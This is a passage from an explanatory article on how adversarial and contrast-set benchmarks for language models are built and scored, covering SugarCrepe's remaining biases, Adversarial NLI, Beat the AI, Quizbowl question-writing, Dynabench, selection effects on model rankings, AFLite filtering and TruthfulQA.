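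Hsieh and colleagues warned that they had removed only two kinds of bias and that others remained. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and tested it on SugarCrepe without the images. It scored 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for a small CLIP model. Even Hsieh and colleagues' best CLIP model did no better, scoring 81.9% when their results are averaged across the seven categories. The captioning model had an advantage because its training included captions from COCO, the photograph collection that supplied SugarCrepe's correct captions, but it still scored 79.0% without that training.

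One of the remaining cues was length. The wrong caption tended to be longer when ChatGPT had added an object or attribute. Llama 2, a language model, was also given only the captions, and its choice was the one to which it assigned the higher total probability. Total probability usually falls as a text gets longer, and Llama 2 chose correctly on more than 90% of these items. When Udandarao and colleagues corrected for length, Llama 2 did no better than chance on added attributes and far worse than chance on added objects.

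They also found that the balancing had worked poorly against models that weren't used for it. The grammar model from the third step scored 52.7%, but two closely related models scored about 68%, and a larger text-only model scored 79.5%. A high SugarCrepe score is therefore poor evidence that a model has compared the caption with the image, although these results don't prove that CLIP uses such cues.

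Later datasets changed the test format. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) gives each image a second correct caption with different wording. According to *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024), the wrong caption is closer in wording to the first correct caption than the second correct caption is. A model that matches on wording will therefore tend to group the wrong caption with the first correct one. This makes superficial matching less effective, but a text-only model can still pick out the wrong caption if it is the least natural of the three.

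Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking correct and wrong captions from the same source and having models match several captions to several images, as Winoground does. A text-only model can't pass a test that requires matching in both directions, because it gives a caption the same score for every image, and passing requires rating the first caption higher for one image and the second caption higher for the other. Of the 17 benchmarks they examined, ten only test whether a model can pick the right caption for an image. A common source matters even with two-way matching. If one pair were a real photograph with a human caption and the other a generated image with a generated caption, a model could pass just by detecting which image and which caption were generated.

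### Who chooses the edits?

Expert-written contrast sets avoid the clumsiness of program-written captions, but they depend on the experts' idea of what matters. Bowman and Dahl object to expert-written tests partly for this reason. Such tests give researchers close control over the data used to judge their own systems, and researchers may unintentionally favour phenomena that their field already studies. Bowman and Dahl accept this in a test designed to diagnose a particular weakness, but consider it harmful in a general benchmark, which is supposed to guide future research.

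Gardner and colleagues have a partial answer. Their pivots come from the original test set, and their edits are meant to test only skills that set already tests. Bowman and Dahl seem to find this reasonable, since they list contrast sets among the promising ways to combine crowd workers, who supply breadth, with experts, who fill the gaps.

The pivot, the original test example, determines the subject and style of the text, but the editor still decides what to change. For example, the editor of the parsing contrast set tested only the attachment of prepositional phrases, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that other ambiguities, such as which words an adjective describes, remained untested.

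The editors' choice of edits also affects the overall score. On DROP, for example, the same model would probably have scored about 20 points higher on a contrast set with only added reasoning steps than on one with only reordered events. Reporting a separate score for each type of edit avoids this problem. An average over types is meaningful only if their proportions reflect something other than the editors' preferences, such as how often each phenomenon occurs in ordinary text.

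### How much can 70 sets show?

Hand-written tests are also small. BoolQ's 339 edited questions form only 70 contrast sets, and the model got every item right in 59.0% of them. If the sets are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$0.590\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.590\times0.410}{70}}=0.590\pm0.115,$$

or 47% to 71%. (The published figure must be rounded, since 41 sets out of 70 would be 58.6% and 42 would be 60.0%.) The same calculation gives a margin of about 6 points for the 150 parsing pairs and 2.4 points for the 974 pairs in ROPES.

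The margin of error for accuracy on BoolQ's edited questions depends on how the errors are distributed across sets. It would be 4.8 points either way if all 339 answers were independent. If the answers within each set were always all right or all wrong, there would in effect be only 70 observations, and the margin would rise to 10.6 points. The model's errors clustered within sets, so the true margin is probably well above 4.8 points. Even with a margin of 10.6 points, the edited score of 71.1% is clearly below the 86.1% on the ordinary test.

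A sample of this size can therefore reveal a large drop, but it does little to help rank similar models. Suppose two models are tested on the same 70 sets, and only one of the two gets the whole set right in 14 cases. One model would have to win at least 12 of those 14 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, which is a 14-point lead in consistency. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand test items, and that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. All ten contrast sets have fewer than 1,000 edited items.

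These intervals reflect only the random choice of pivots. They leave out variation between editors, which could be considerable because two people revising the same film review usually change different parts of it. A second team would have to edit the same pivots independently to measure how much this affects the scores.

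## How are test examples written against a live model?

Contrast-set editors don't use a model's answers, so they may miss distinctions that a particular model gets wrong. In adversarial data collection, writers look for errors using the answers of the model they are trying to fool, called the adversary model. Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI (ANLI) this way, in three rounds.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

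The writers were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each round had six steps:

1. A writer receives a context, which is a passage of several sentences, and a target label: "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis, the second sentence of an NLI pair, that fits the target label but might mislead the model.
3. The model classifies the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
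4. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries again with the same context and label, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds. If the model picks another label, the writer explains why it may have failed.
5. Two other people judge each pair that fooled the model. If both agree with the writer, the pair is a verified model error. If only one agrees, a third person breaks the tie. When two verifiers agree on a different label, theirs replaces the writer's. Pairs without any agreement are dropped.
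6. The researchers train a new model on the collected pairs and on older datasets, and it becomes the adversary in the next round.

The target model in round 1 was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. For round 2, Nie and colleagues switched to the stronger RoBERTa and added the round 1 data and a fact-checking dataset to its training set. For round 3, they also added the round 2 data.

Rounds 2 and 3 also used several copies of RoBERTa, trained from different random starting points, and the system picked one at random for each attempt. With a single copy, a writer could find one of its quirks and exploit it repeatedly. But the copies all had the same design, so writers could still exploit weaknesses common to RoBERTa models.

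The test set contains only verified model errors. Nie and colleagues wanted a benchmark that the best current models would fail, so they left out pairs the model got right. They needed the verification because an apparent error may be the writer's mistake. By design, the round 1 model scores zero on its own test set. The training set also includes relabelled pairs and all the pairs the model got right, which nobody checked. Based on the overall error rate, only about 6% of the training pairs are verified model errors.

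In ANLI, some writers contributed only to the test set. This was done because a model can learn the habits of the people who wrote its training data, which would raise its score on test items by the same people. Nie and colleagues found the difference negligible, but their figures suggest a small effect. Models trained on all three rounds scored 3 to 5 points lower on the test-only writers' items than on the whole test set, while models that had not trained on ANLI scored about the same on both.

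### What fooled the models?

In one item from round 2, a Wikipedia passage defines a melee weapon as "any weapon used in direct hand-to-hand combat" and contrasts it with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction. The writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model predicted entailment. The passage supports the claim about hand-to-hand combat but contradicts the one about ranged combat, so the sentence as a whole is false.

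The first two verifiers split between contradiction and neutral on this item, and a third chose contradiction. The neutral vote is defensible because a reader has to infer from the passage's contrast between the two kinds of weapon that melee weapons are useless at a distance.

In another item, Greg fills in a survey and gives "all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The hypothesis says he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers called this a contradiction, presumably because "some" usually suggests "not all". The model answered entailment, which is correct in formal logic, where "all" implies "some" as long as there was any information to give. Verification shows that other people read the pair as the writer did, but other readings may also be reasonable.

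A few labels also depend on when the example was written. "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" counts as entailed because films with that title came out in 1978 and 2004, and the writer was working in 2019.

A linguist tagged 500 verified errors from each round with the kinds of inference they needed, often more than one per item. The most common was reasoning from outside knowledge, which rose from 53% of items in round 1 to 63% in round 3. For example, a reader must know that lampposts don't move to infer "The Lamppost was stationary" from a news report about a motorcyclist who hit one. Inferences from numbers and dates fell from 38% in round 1 to 32% in round 2. The round 3 figure is 10% in the paper's table but 17% in its text. The linguist flagged 3% to 4% of items in each round as ambiguous or debatable.

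Nie and colleagues suggest that training on earlier rounds made the models more robust and pushed writers towards harder inferences. A change in the source texts could also explain the fall in numerical items. In rounds 1 and 2, all the contexts came from Wikipedia, whose articles often open with dates, and over 70% of the contexts contained numbers. Round 3 added news, fiction, how-to guides and transcripts of trials and political debates, and the share of contexts with numbers fell to 42%.

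The tags also can't show which kinds of inference were hardest for the models. They cover only successful attempts, so a kind of inference may be common simply because writers tried it often.

### What does the verified model error rate measure?

The verified model error rate is the share of written examples that the adversary gets wrong and other people confirm:

$$\text{verified model error rate}=\frac{\text{model errors that other people confirm}}{\text{all examples that writers submit to the model}}.$$

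The table also gives the rate of apparent errors, before verification, and two measures of effort per verified error.

| Round | Apparent errors | Verified errors | Mean tries | Median tries | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 2 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 4 | 355 |
| 3, all texts | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 5 | 337 |

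Unlike held-out accuracy, the verified error rate measures how often people succeed when they try to make a model fail. RoBERTa models got over 92% of the SNLI test set right, yet in round 2 crowd workers still produced a verified error about once in every twelve examples. The number of tries and the time taken show how much effort each error took, which no accuracy score does. The writers also produce new examples for each new target model, so developers can't raise a model's score by tuning it to a familiar test.

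These figures depend heavily on verification, which ruled out about 38% of the apparent errors in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3. A possible reason for the increase is that writers turn to borderline cases when clear ones no longer fool the model.

The rate also depends on who writes the examples, what they earn and which texts they work with. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it can be used to compare models only if the writers are equally good and the contexts equally difficult. From round 2 to round 3, for example, the rate on Wikipedia passages fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, but the overall rate rose slightly, which on its own might suggest a worse model.

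The larger drop after round 1 has several possible causes. The second adversary was a stronger kind of model with more training data, and writers faced a different copy of it from one attempt to the next. The limit on tries was also higher, so writers could continue after five failures on a passage, which may have raised the average number of tries and lowered the error rate. Nie and colleagues paid a bonus for each verified error and raised the pay as the rounds became harder. Without these incentives, writers might have given up sooner and the later models would have looked more robust. No round varied the pay alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

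### Changing only the adversary

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) repeated the same collection procedure against three models of increasing strength: BiDAF (an older network without language-model pretraining), BERT and RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages.

A writer reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model answers the same question, and the system computes the F1 word overlap between the two answers. If the score is above 40%, the model wins and the writer has to try again. For example, if the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the F1 is 80%, so the writer gets no credit for a trivial difference. Writers earned $2 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model.

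The researchers kept only questions that the model got wrong, for both training and testing, and collected 12,000 against each adversary. They then gave each validation and test question to three other people and counted it as answerable if at least one gave the same answer as the writer. This check is more lenient than ANLI's, which required two people to agree with the writer.

| Adversary | F1 on SQuAD | Questions that beat it | Mean seconds per task | Answerable | People's F1 on the test questions |
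|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 552 | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 722 | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 686 | 82.6% | 73.7 |

Writers beat stronger models less often. The instructions, pay and type of passage stayed the same, so the fall probably reflects the model much more than the drop between ANLI's first two rounds does. However, the percentages include questions that nobody else could answer. If the answerable share was the same for all the questions that beat the model, the confirmed rates were about 52%, 40% and 36%.

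People also did worse on questions written against stronger models. Some of the difficulty therefore affects people as well as models, or comes from unclear questions and disputed answers. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that as the adversarial model improves, it gets harder to separate the quality of the questions from their difficulty.

The questions also changed. In samples of 100, 57% of ordinary SQuAD questions used almost the same words as the passage did to state the answer, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF. To beat the stronger models, writers increasingly had to ask questions that required background knowledge or several steps of inference. They also adapted to particular weaknesses. For example, 11% of the questions written against BiDAF required a comparison, but only 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa did.

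Bartolo and colleagues used a single trained copy of each adversary, and only that copy made some of the errors. When they retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, it gave exactly the right answer to 19% of the test questions written against BERT, although the original copy had answered none of them correctly. This supports Nie and colleagues' decision to use several copies.

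DROP and Quoref, for which Gardner and colleagues later made contrast sets, had already used this method in a more limited way. Their question writers also had to beat a model, but DROP restricted the types of answer and Quoref asked only about what words refer to. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish all these projects from adversarial filtering, in which researchers run a model over a finished pool of examples and remove the easy ones. A writer who sees the model's answers can adjust the next question to them, which filtering doesn't allow.

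### Showing writers why the model answered as it did

In ANLI, writers saw only the model's probabilities. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) also showed writers which words had led to an answer. Its writers came from the Quizbowl community. Quizbowl is a trivia contest in which each question is a paragraph of clues that start hard and become easier. Players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer, so a good question should keep a model from answering correctly for as long as possible.

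As a writer typed, the screen displayed the model's top five guesses and the point at which it first got the answer right. It also highlighted the words that mattered most. One adversary was a search system that matched the question against stored text, so the highlights came from its matches. The other was a neural network, for which Wallace and colleagues computed the importance of word $i$ as

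$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\cdot v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the word in the network and $f$ is the network's score for its prediction. The product estimates how much the score would fall if the word were removed.

The paper describes how a writer revised one question whose answer is Johannes Brahms. The writer first mentioned Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown the composer some pieces, and the model immediately answered correctly. The writer noticed that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms and replaced it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The model then answered Chopin. Later, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" let the model answer correctly again, so the writer translated the title into German.

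In total, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions. They could submit a question even if it had not fooled the model, and they competed for prizes instead of earning a bonus for each model error. The collection therefore includes questions that did not fool the model, unlike the ANLI test set, which contains only model errors.

To check that the adversarial questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, along with 60 ordinary championship questions. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 42% of the text still unread, compared with 28% for the ordinary ones. In *Beat the AI*, by contrast, people did worse as the adversary improved. Quizbowl writers may have avoided this because they are experts who know their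 format's rules, including that the last clue should be easy.

In a sample of 100 questions, 38% paraphrased familiar clues and 25% needed several steps of reasoning. Another 26% used clues that were new to the models, such as a critic's remark about the price of eggs in a play. Errors on new clues may reflect a lack of knowledge more than a failure to understand language.

The system that questions were written against affected which other systems they fooled. Questions written against the search system also fooled the neural networks, including one that nobody had targeted, but those written against the neural network hardly affected the search system.

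The highlights' contribution is less clear, because no group of writers worked without them. In the editing logs, one writer fooled the search system by replacing highlighted words. Another followed the highlights at every step, failed to fool the network and gave up. Writers said in interviews that the interface was most useful for exposing overused clues. One had not realized that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna.

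### Dynabench

These projects each built their own interface. In September 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, an open-source website where research groups could collect examples this way. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argued that a system's quality is better measured by how easily people can fool it than by a static benchmark. Comparing systems this way requires similar conditions, but the conditions in Dynabench's first four tasks were very different, as Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Dynabench*.

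| Task | Examples | Verified model error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 41,255 | 43.90% |

For hate speech, the project hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. In later rounds, the analysts also made minimal edits that reversed the label for about half of their entries, which combines adversarial writing with the idea behind contrast sets. For sentiment, some writers invented a sentence and others edited one from a real review. The edited sentences had more varied language. Kiela and colleagues warn that the error rates may not be comparable between tasks.

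Even error rates for the same task may not be comparable. The inference task consists of the three ANLI rounds, which had an overall verified error rate of 9.52%, and a new fourth round, which had added only about 1,000 examples by then. Even if all of those had been verified errors, the combined rate would have been about 10%, so the 33.24% must have been calculated differently.

Kiela and colleagues also discuss objections to the method:

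- **Cost:** An ANLI example cost about $1 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The cost should rise further as models become harder to fool, though the datasets may also stay useful for longer.
- **Changing tests:** Writers may concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses while newer models lose abilities that earlier rounds tested. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing on every round and on good static test sets.
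- **Dependence on the adversary:** Examples may suit one design of model too closely. The fourth inference round used two models with different designs to reduce this risk.
- **Unnatural text:** People who are trying to fool a model may write things that nobody would otherwise say. Kiela and colleagues suggest mixing in examples that people wrote for other purposes.
- **Open-ended answers:** The method is simplest when an answer is clearly right or wrong. For generated text, the platform could ask the writer whether the output is good enough, but this makes the writer's judgment part of the score.

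In September 2021, Facebook AI (2021) invited other researchers to set up their own tasks. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced most of the setup to writing a short configuration file. By then, 5,595 crowd workers had contributed to 559,229 examples across 24 tasks, and the platform had added questions about images and a Quizbowl task. Each task's owner had to find and pay the writers, so the choice of writers and their pay, which both affect the error rate, could differ between tasks.

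Another project, *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing* (2024), continued the work on tools for trivia writers. The paper credits the mentorship of Jordan Boyd-Graber, who had worked on the original Quizbowl study.

Facebook, by then renamed Meta, later stopped running Dynabench. Facebook Research's *dynabench* code page now directs developers to MLCommons, a non-profit that produces AI benchmarks. MLCommons placed the platform in a working group on data for machine learning, together with DataPerf, a project that benchmarks datasets. An undated page for MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* lists plans for three new tasks a year and improvements for experiments with large language models, and includes finding sustainable funding as an objective.

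It is unclear whether those plans went ahead, or whether anyone was collecting examples on Dynabench in 2025 and 2026. MLCommons news headlines from between June and November 2025 mention a benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety restrictions, but they don't mention Dynabench. This doesn't prove that the platform had closed.

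## How much of a low adversarial score comes from selecting the model's own errors?

The round 1 test set of ANLI contains only confirmed errors of one BERT model, so that model scores zero on it. Bowman and Dahl point out that anyone could build such a test for any model that makes mistakes, so we learn nothing from the zero alone. A low score on selected items is informative only when compared with other models' scores on the same items, or with the same model's score on items chosen without regard to its errors.

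### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 items right, and B also misses 100 of the 200 items that A misses. Their scores then depend on which model's errors make up the test.

| Test items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| A's 200 errors | 0% | 50% |
| B's 200 errors | 50% | 0% |

If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of items that each model misses, B's score on A's errors is

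$$1-\frac{|E_A\cap E_B|}{|E_A|}.$$

B's other 100 errors don't count against it, because A got those items right and they are not in the test.

B's 50% is also well below its usual 80%. If the two models' errors were independent, B would still score 80% on the items that A misses. It scores 50% because some items are hard for both models. We can therefore split A's fall from 80% to zero into 30 points that an equally good model also loses and 50 points that A loses only because the test consists of its own errors.

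Some errors are also accidents. Suppose model C answers at random, with an 80% chance of success on every item. It will miss about 200 of the 1,000 items, but if it tries those 200 again, it will get about 160 of them right. Its failures had nothing to do with the items. Most models fall between this extreme and a model that repeats every error. If a model gets item $i$ right with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected score when it retries its failures is

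$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

For example, a model that always gets 700 items right, always gets 100 wrong and gets the other 200 right half the time has an accuracy of 80%. If it retried only the items it got wrong, it would score about 25%. A retrained copy of BERT in *Beat the AI* showed a similar effect when it got 19% of the original copy's failures exactly right.

### Adversarial NLI by model and round

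Nie and colleagues tested several models on all three rounds of ANLI, including XLNet, another pretrained language model. Random guessing would score 33%. In the table, "all data" means SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset and the training data from all three rounds.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 (adversary) | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
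| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus fact-checking data and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 (adversary) | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (adversary) | 91.0 |
| BERT | All data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | All data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | All data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | All data | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

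On round 1 of ANLI, BERT scored zero and a RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 47.6%, partly because RoBERTa was the better model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a range of models trained on SNLI and MNLI. About half of them, the weaker ones, scored at chance on round 1. A model of BERT's ability that had played no part in the collection would therefore probably have scored about 33%. On that estimate, BERT lost about 53 of the 86.7 points it scored on MNLI for reasons that also affected similar models, and the other 33 because the examples were selected from its own errors. The split is rough, partly because ANLI's passages differ from MNLI's.

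The collection records provide the other comparison, with items that weren't selected for the model's errors. In round 1, BERT gave the label the writer intended on about 70% of all submissions. In rounds 2 and 3, the RoBERTa adversaries did so on about 83%, but they scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on the resulting test sets. The percentages for all submissions include unchecked labels, so they aren't true accuracies, but they do show that the adversaries handled most of the examples written to fool them.

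The adversaries in rounds 2 and 3 scored above zero because an example only had to fool one of several copies of RoBERTa. Selection still affected the ranking of models. When both were trained only on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT by about four points on MNLI but scored 3.5 points below it on round 2 and 6.7 below it on round 3. When both were trained on all the data, RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on round 1, where BERT had been the adversary, and by less than one point on rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa had been. RoBERTa also beat XLNet on round 1 and scored slightly below it on the other two. Nie and colleagues conclude that writers had found examples that RoBERTa models in general often get wrong, and that more training examples alone would not fix this.

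But the later rounds were hard for other models too. The BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI wasn't used to collect rounds 2 and 3, yet it scored about 29% on both, slightly but reliably below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT probably made many of the same errors as RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern with more models. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better, and RoBERTa was well below chance.

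The best models gained little from reading the passages, judging by the scores of the model that saw only second sentences. On round 2, RoBERTa scored 48.9% with the passage and 46.3% without it. On round 3, the scores were 44.4% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues considered whether poor training data explained the low scores, but RoBERTa reached about 86% on MNLI after training on ANLI alone. They concluded that the test items were very difficult.

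Selection could also explain the near tie. Writers designed the items in these rounds to fool RoBERTa models that read both texts, so selection lowers that version's score more than the score of a version that reads only the second sentence. XLNet also read both texts, and nobody had designed the items to fool it, but it scored only 50.7% on round 2, about four points above the 46.3% for RoBERTa without the passage. Most of the difficulty was therefore not specific to RoBERTa. The 46.3% is also well above chance, so the second sentences still contained artifacts.

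### Newer models on the same items

In 2024, *Lost in Inference* reported that even the largest models it tested did not exceed 70% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested later models. None of these had been used as an adversary to select ANLI's examples, and the researchers did not train them on the task. All except Grok 4.7 answered without reasoning first.

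| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |

For comparison, the RoBERTa model released with ANLI, which was trained on ANLI data, averaged 56.1%. The models that answered directly scored 10 to 37 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI. Selection against their own errors can't explain that gap, because the items date from 2019, before these models existed. The models may still share some of RoBERTa's weaknesses.

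Grok 4.7 did better on ANLI than on MNLI, but it answered only 400 items per task, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about the result. We also can't tell from these scores how the leading models of 2026 would do, because the only OpenAI model tested dates from 2024 and no models from Anthropic or Google were included.

The same study offers some evidence that adversarial collection improved the test. When the researchers deleted every noun, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.9% to about 68% on MNLI and from 75.2% to about 45% on ANLI. So ANLI contains fewer items that a model can solve from the remaining words. Differences in length and subject may also contribute to the gap.

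### Letting a program choose the hard items

Adversarial filtering applies selection to examples that already exist. *WinoGrande* (2019), which presented a large collection of pronoun questions in the style of Winograd schemas, introduced a filtering program called AFLite. It works as follows:

1. Researchers fine-tune the adversary model on a small part of the data and then discard that part. For WinoGrande, they used RoBERTa and 6,000 of about 53,000 items.
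2. The adversary converts each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents it.
3. The program splits the items at random many times. Each time, it trains a simple classifier on one part and uses it to predict the labels of the other.
4. It calculates how predictable each item is and removes the most predictable ones.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 on the remaining items until few are predictable enough to remove or the dataset reaches a chosen size.

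The predictability of item $i$ is the share of correct predictions among those from classifiers that had not trained on it:

$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i}{\text{all predictions for item } i}.$$

If eight of ten classifiers predict an item's label correctly, its score is 0.8, and the program can remove it when the threshold is 0.75.

Earlier filtering methods had to retrain a large model in every round, while AFLite retrains only simple classifiers. AFLite also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to change, as contrast sets do. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that AFLite can remove examples with artifacts that nobody has identified.

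AFLite's weakness is that it removes predictable items whether the adversary predicts them from a cue or through real skill at the task. The lists of numbers come from a model that has already learned something about the task, so they may reflect that skill as well as artifacts.

Phang and colleagues examined how adversarial filtering changes a test set. They filtered the validation sets of four datasets, two of NLI and two of common-sense questions, with each of 18 adversary models. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on each filtered set. They trained the filter's simple classifiers only on training items so that the test items wouldn't influence the filter.

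Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary, especially on the two NLI datasets. One reason is that the scores had moved closer together. If 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, neighbours in the ranking are on average about 0.6 points apart, which is less than the margin of error of about one point that a single score would have even with 10,000 items.

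Noise of this kind should raise a model's rank as often as it lowers it. But when the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being tested, the tested model's rank never rose, and all but the weakest models fell several places. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned the two versions separately, so the versions shared only their pretraining. A model can therefore be at a disadvantage when another model with the same pretraining selected the items. This is easy to overlook when many groups reuse the same pretrained models.

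Filtering also disproportionately kept items whose labels people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each validation item in SNLI and MNLI, and they had agreed less on the items that remained after filtering with a stronger adversary. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items in a two-label test have the wrong gold label, and a model finds the true answer as often on those items as on the rest.

| True accuracy of the adversary | Items marked wrong | Of these, mislabelled |
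|---|---|---|
| 80% | 212 | 16 (8%) |
| 95% | 68 | 19 (28%) |

A better adversary makes fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether their low-agreement items were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult. They suggest that where people truly disagree, a test should compare a model's predictions with the whole distribution of human answers. Human verification, as in ANLI, removes many bad labels, but AFLite has no such step.

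### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" for any method that keeps the examples a model fails, including those people write against a live model, as on Dynabench. Their main objection is that such tests reward models for being "different without being better". A new model can outscore the one used to select the examples by making fewer errors or just different ones, because the test lacks the items that would expose its new errors.

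Suppose the test again consists of A's 200 errors, and the new models include D, which is no better than A, and E, which makes half as many errors as A.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 items | Errors shared with A | Score on A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| D | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| E | 100 | 90 | 55% |

D wins by a wide margin, although E is clearly the best model on the full test. Bowman and Dahl imagine a developer who exploits this by pretraining a model only on data the adversary never saw, so that the model and the adversary share fewer mistakes. The AFLite experiments show a mild sign of the same effect. On three of the four datasets, the weakest models scored slightly higher as the adversary became stronger, presumably because their errors were less like those of the strong adversaries.

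Their other objection is that selection removes most of the items that test skills the adversary has already mastered. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 items involve negation and A misses only three of them. A later model that gets 30% of the negation items wrong would lose 9 points on the full test. On A's errors, it could lose at most three items out of 200, or 1.5 points, so the score would hardly reflect the loss of the skill. Bowman and Dahl add that selection makes a dataset less varied and therefore less suitable as a test of the whole task.

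Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, reply partly that they are more interested in worst-case performance than in average performance, because people may use these systems where failures matter. It is reasonable to look for errors for this purpose, but that doesn't justify using the selected errors to rank models, since the set may not include another model's worst cases.

Using several adversaries makes the comparison fairer. If researchers pool the errors of A and B from the first example, they get 300 items, and each model scores 33%. But an equally good model that played no part in the selection will usually score higher. If it shares 100 errors with A and 100 with B, including 60 that all three models make, it gets 140 of the 300 items wrong and scores 53%. Kiela and colleagues concede that no set of adversaries can account for future models. They assume a mix of designs is a reasonable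 approximation, provided the models are already fairly good at the task.

Repeated rounds help reveal skills that a newer model has lost, because writers can attack it wherever it has become weak. Kiela and colleagues would still score models on old rounds and static tests, but they expect writers to expose every bias eventually. However, writers may not think to retest something that earlier models handled well, so a static test with broad coverage detects such losses more reliably.

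Researchers can also compare how hard each model is to fool, using the verified model error rate. Writers attack each model separately, so no model faces items chosen for another model's errors. Bowman and Dahl reject turning one model's errors into a fixed test for others, but they suggest periodic competitions of this kind, alongside more frequent tests on ordinary benchmarks. In *Beat the AI*, the closest example of such a comparison, the models with higher ordinary scores were also harder to fool.

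### TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Selection also affects tests for general-purpose models. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, dropped most of those it answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model.

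GPT-3's score on the 437 filtered questions partly reflects the filtering, and so does any comparison with smaller models that weren't used to filter them. This matters for TruthfulQA's best-known finding, that larger models were often less truthful. The 380 unfiltered questions are a useful check, though not a fully independent one, since the researchers wrote them after learning what misled GPT-3. The same trend appeared in model families that weren't used for filtering, which is further evidence that selection doesn't explain the whole finding.

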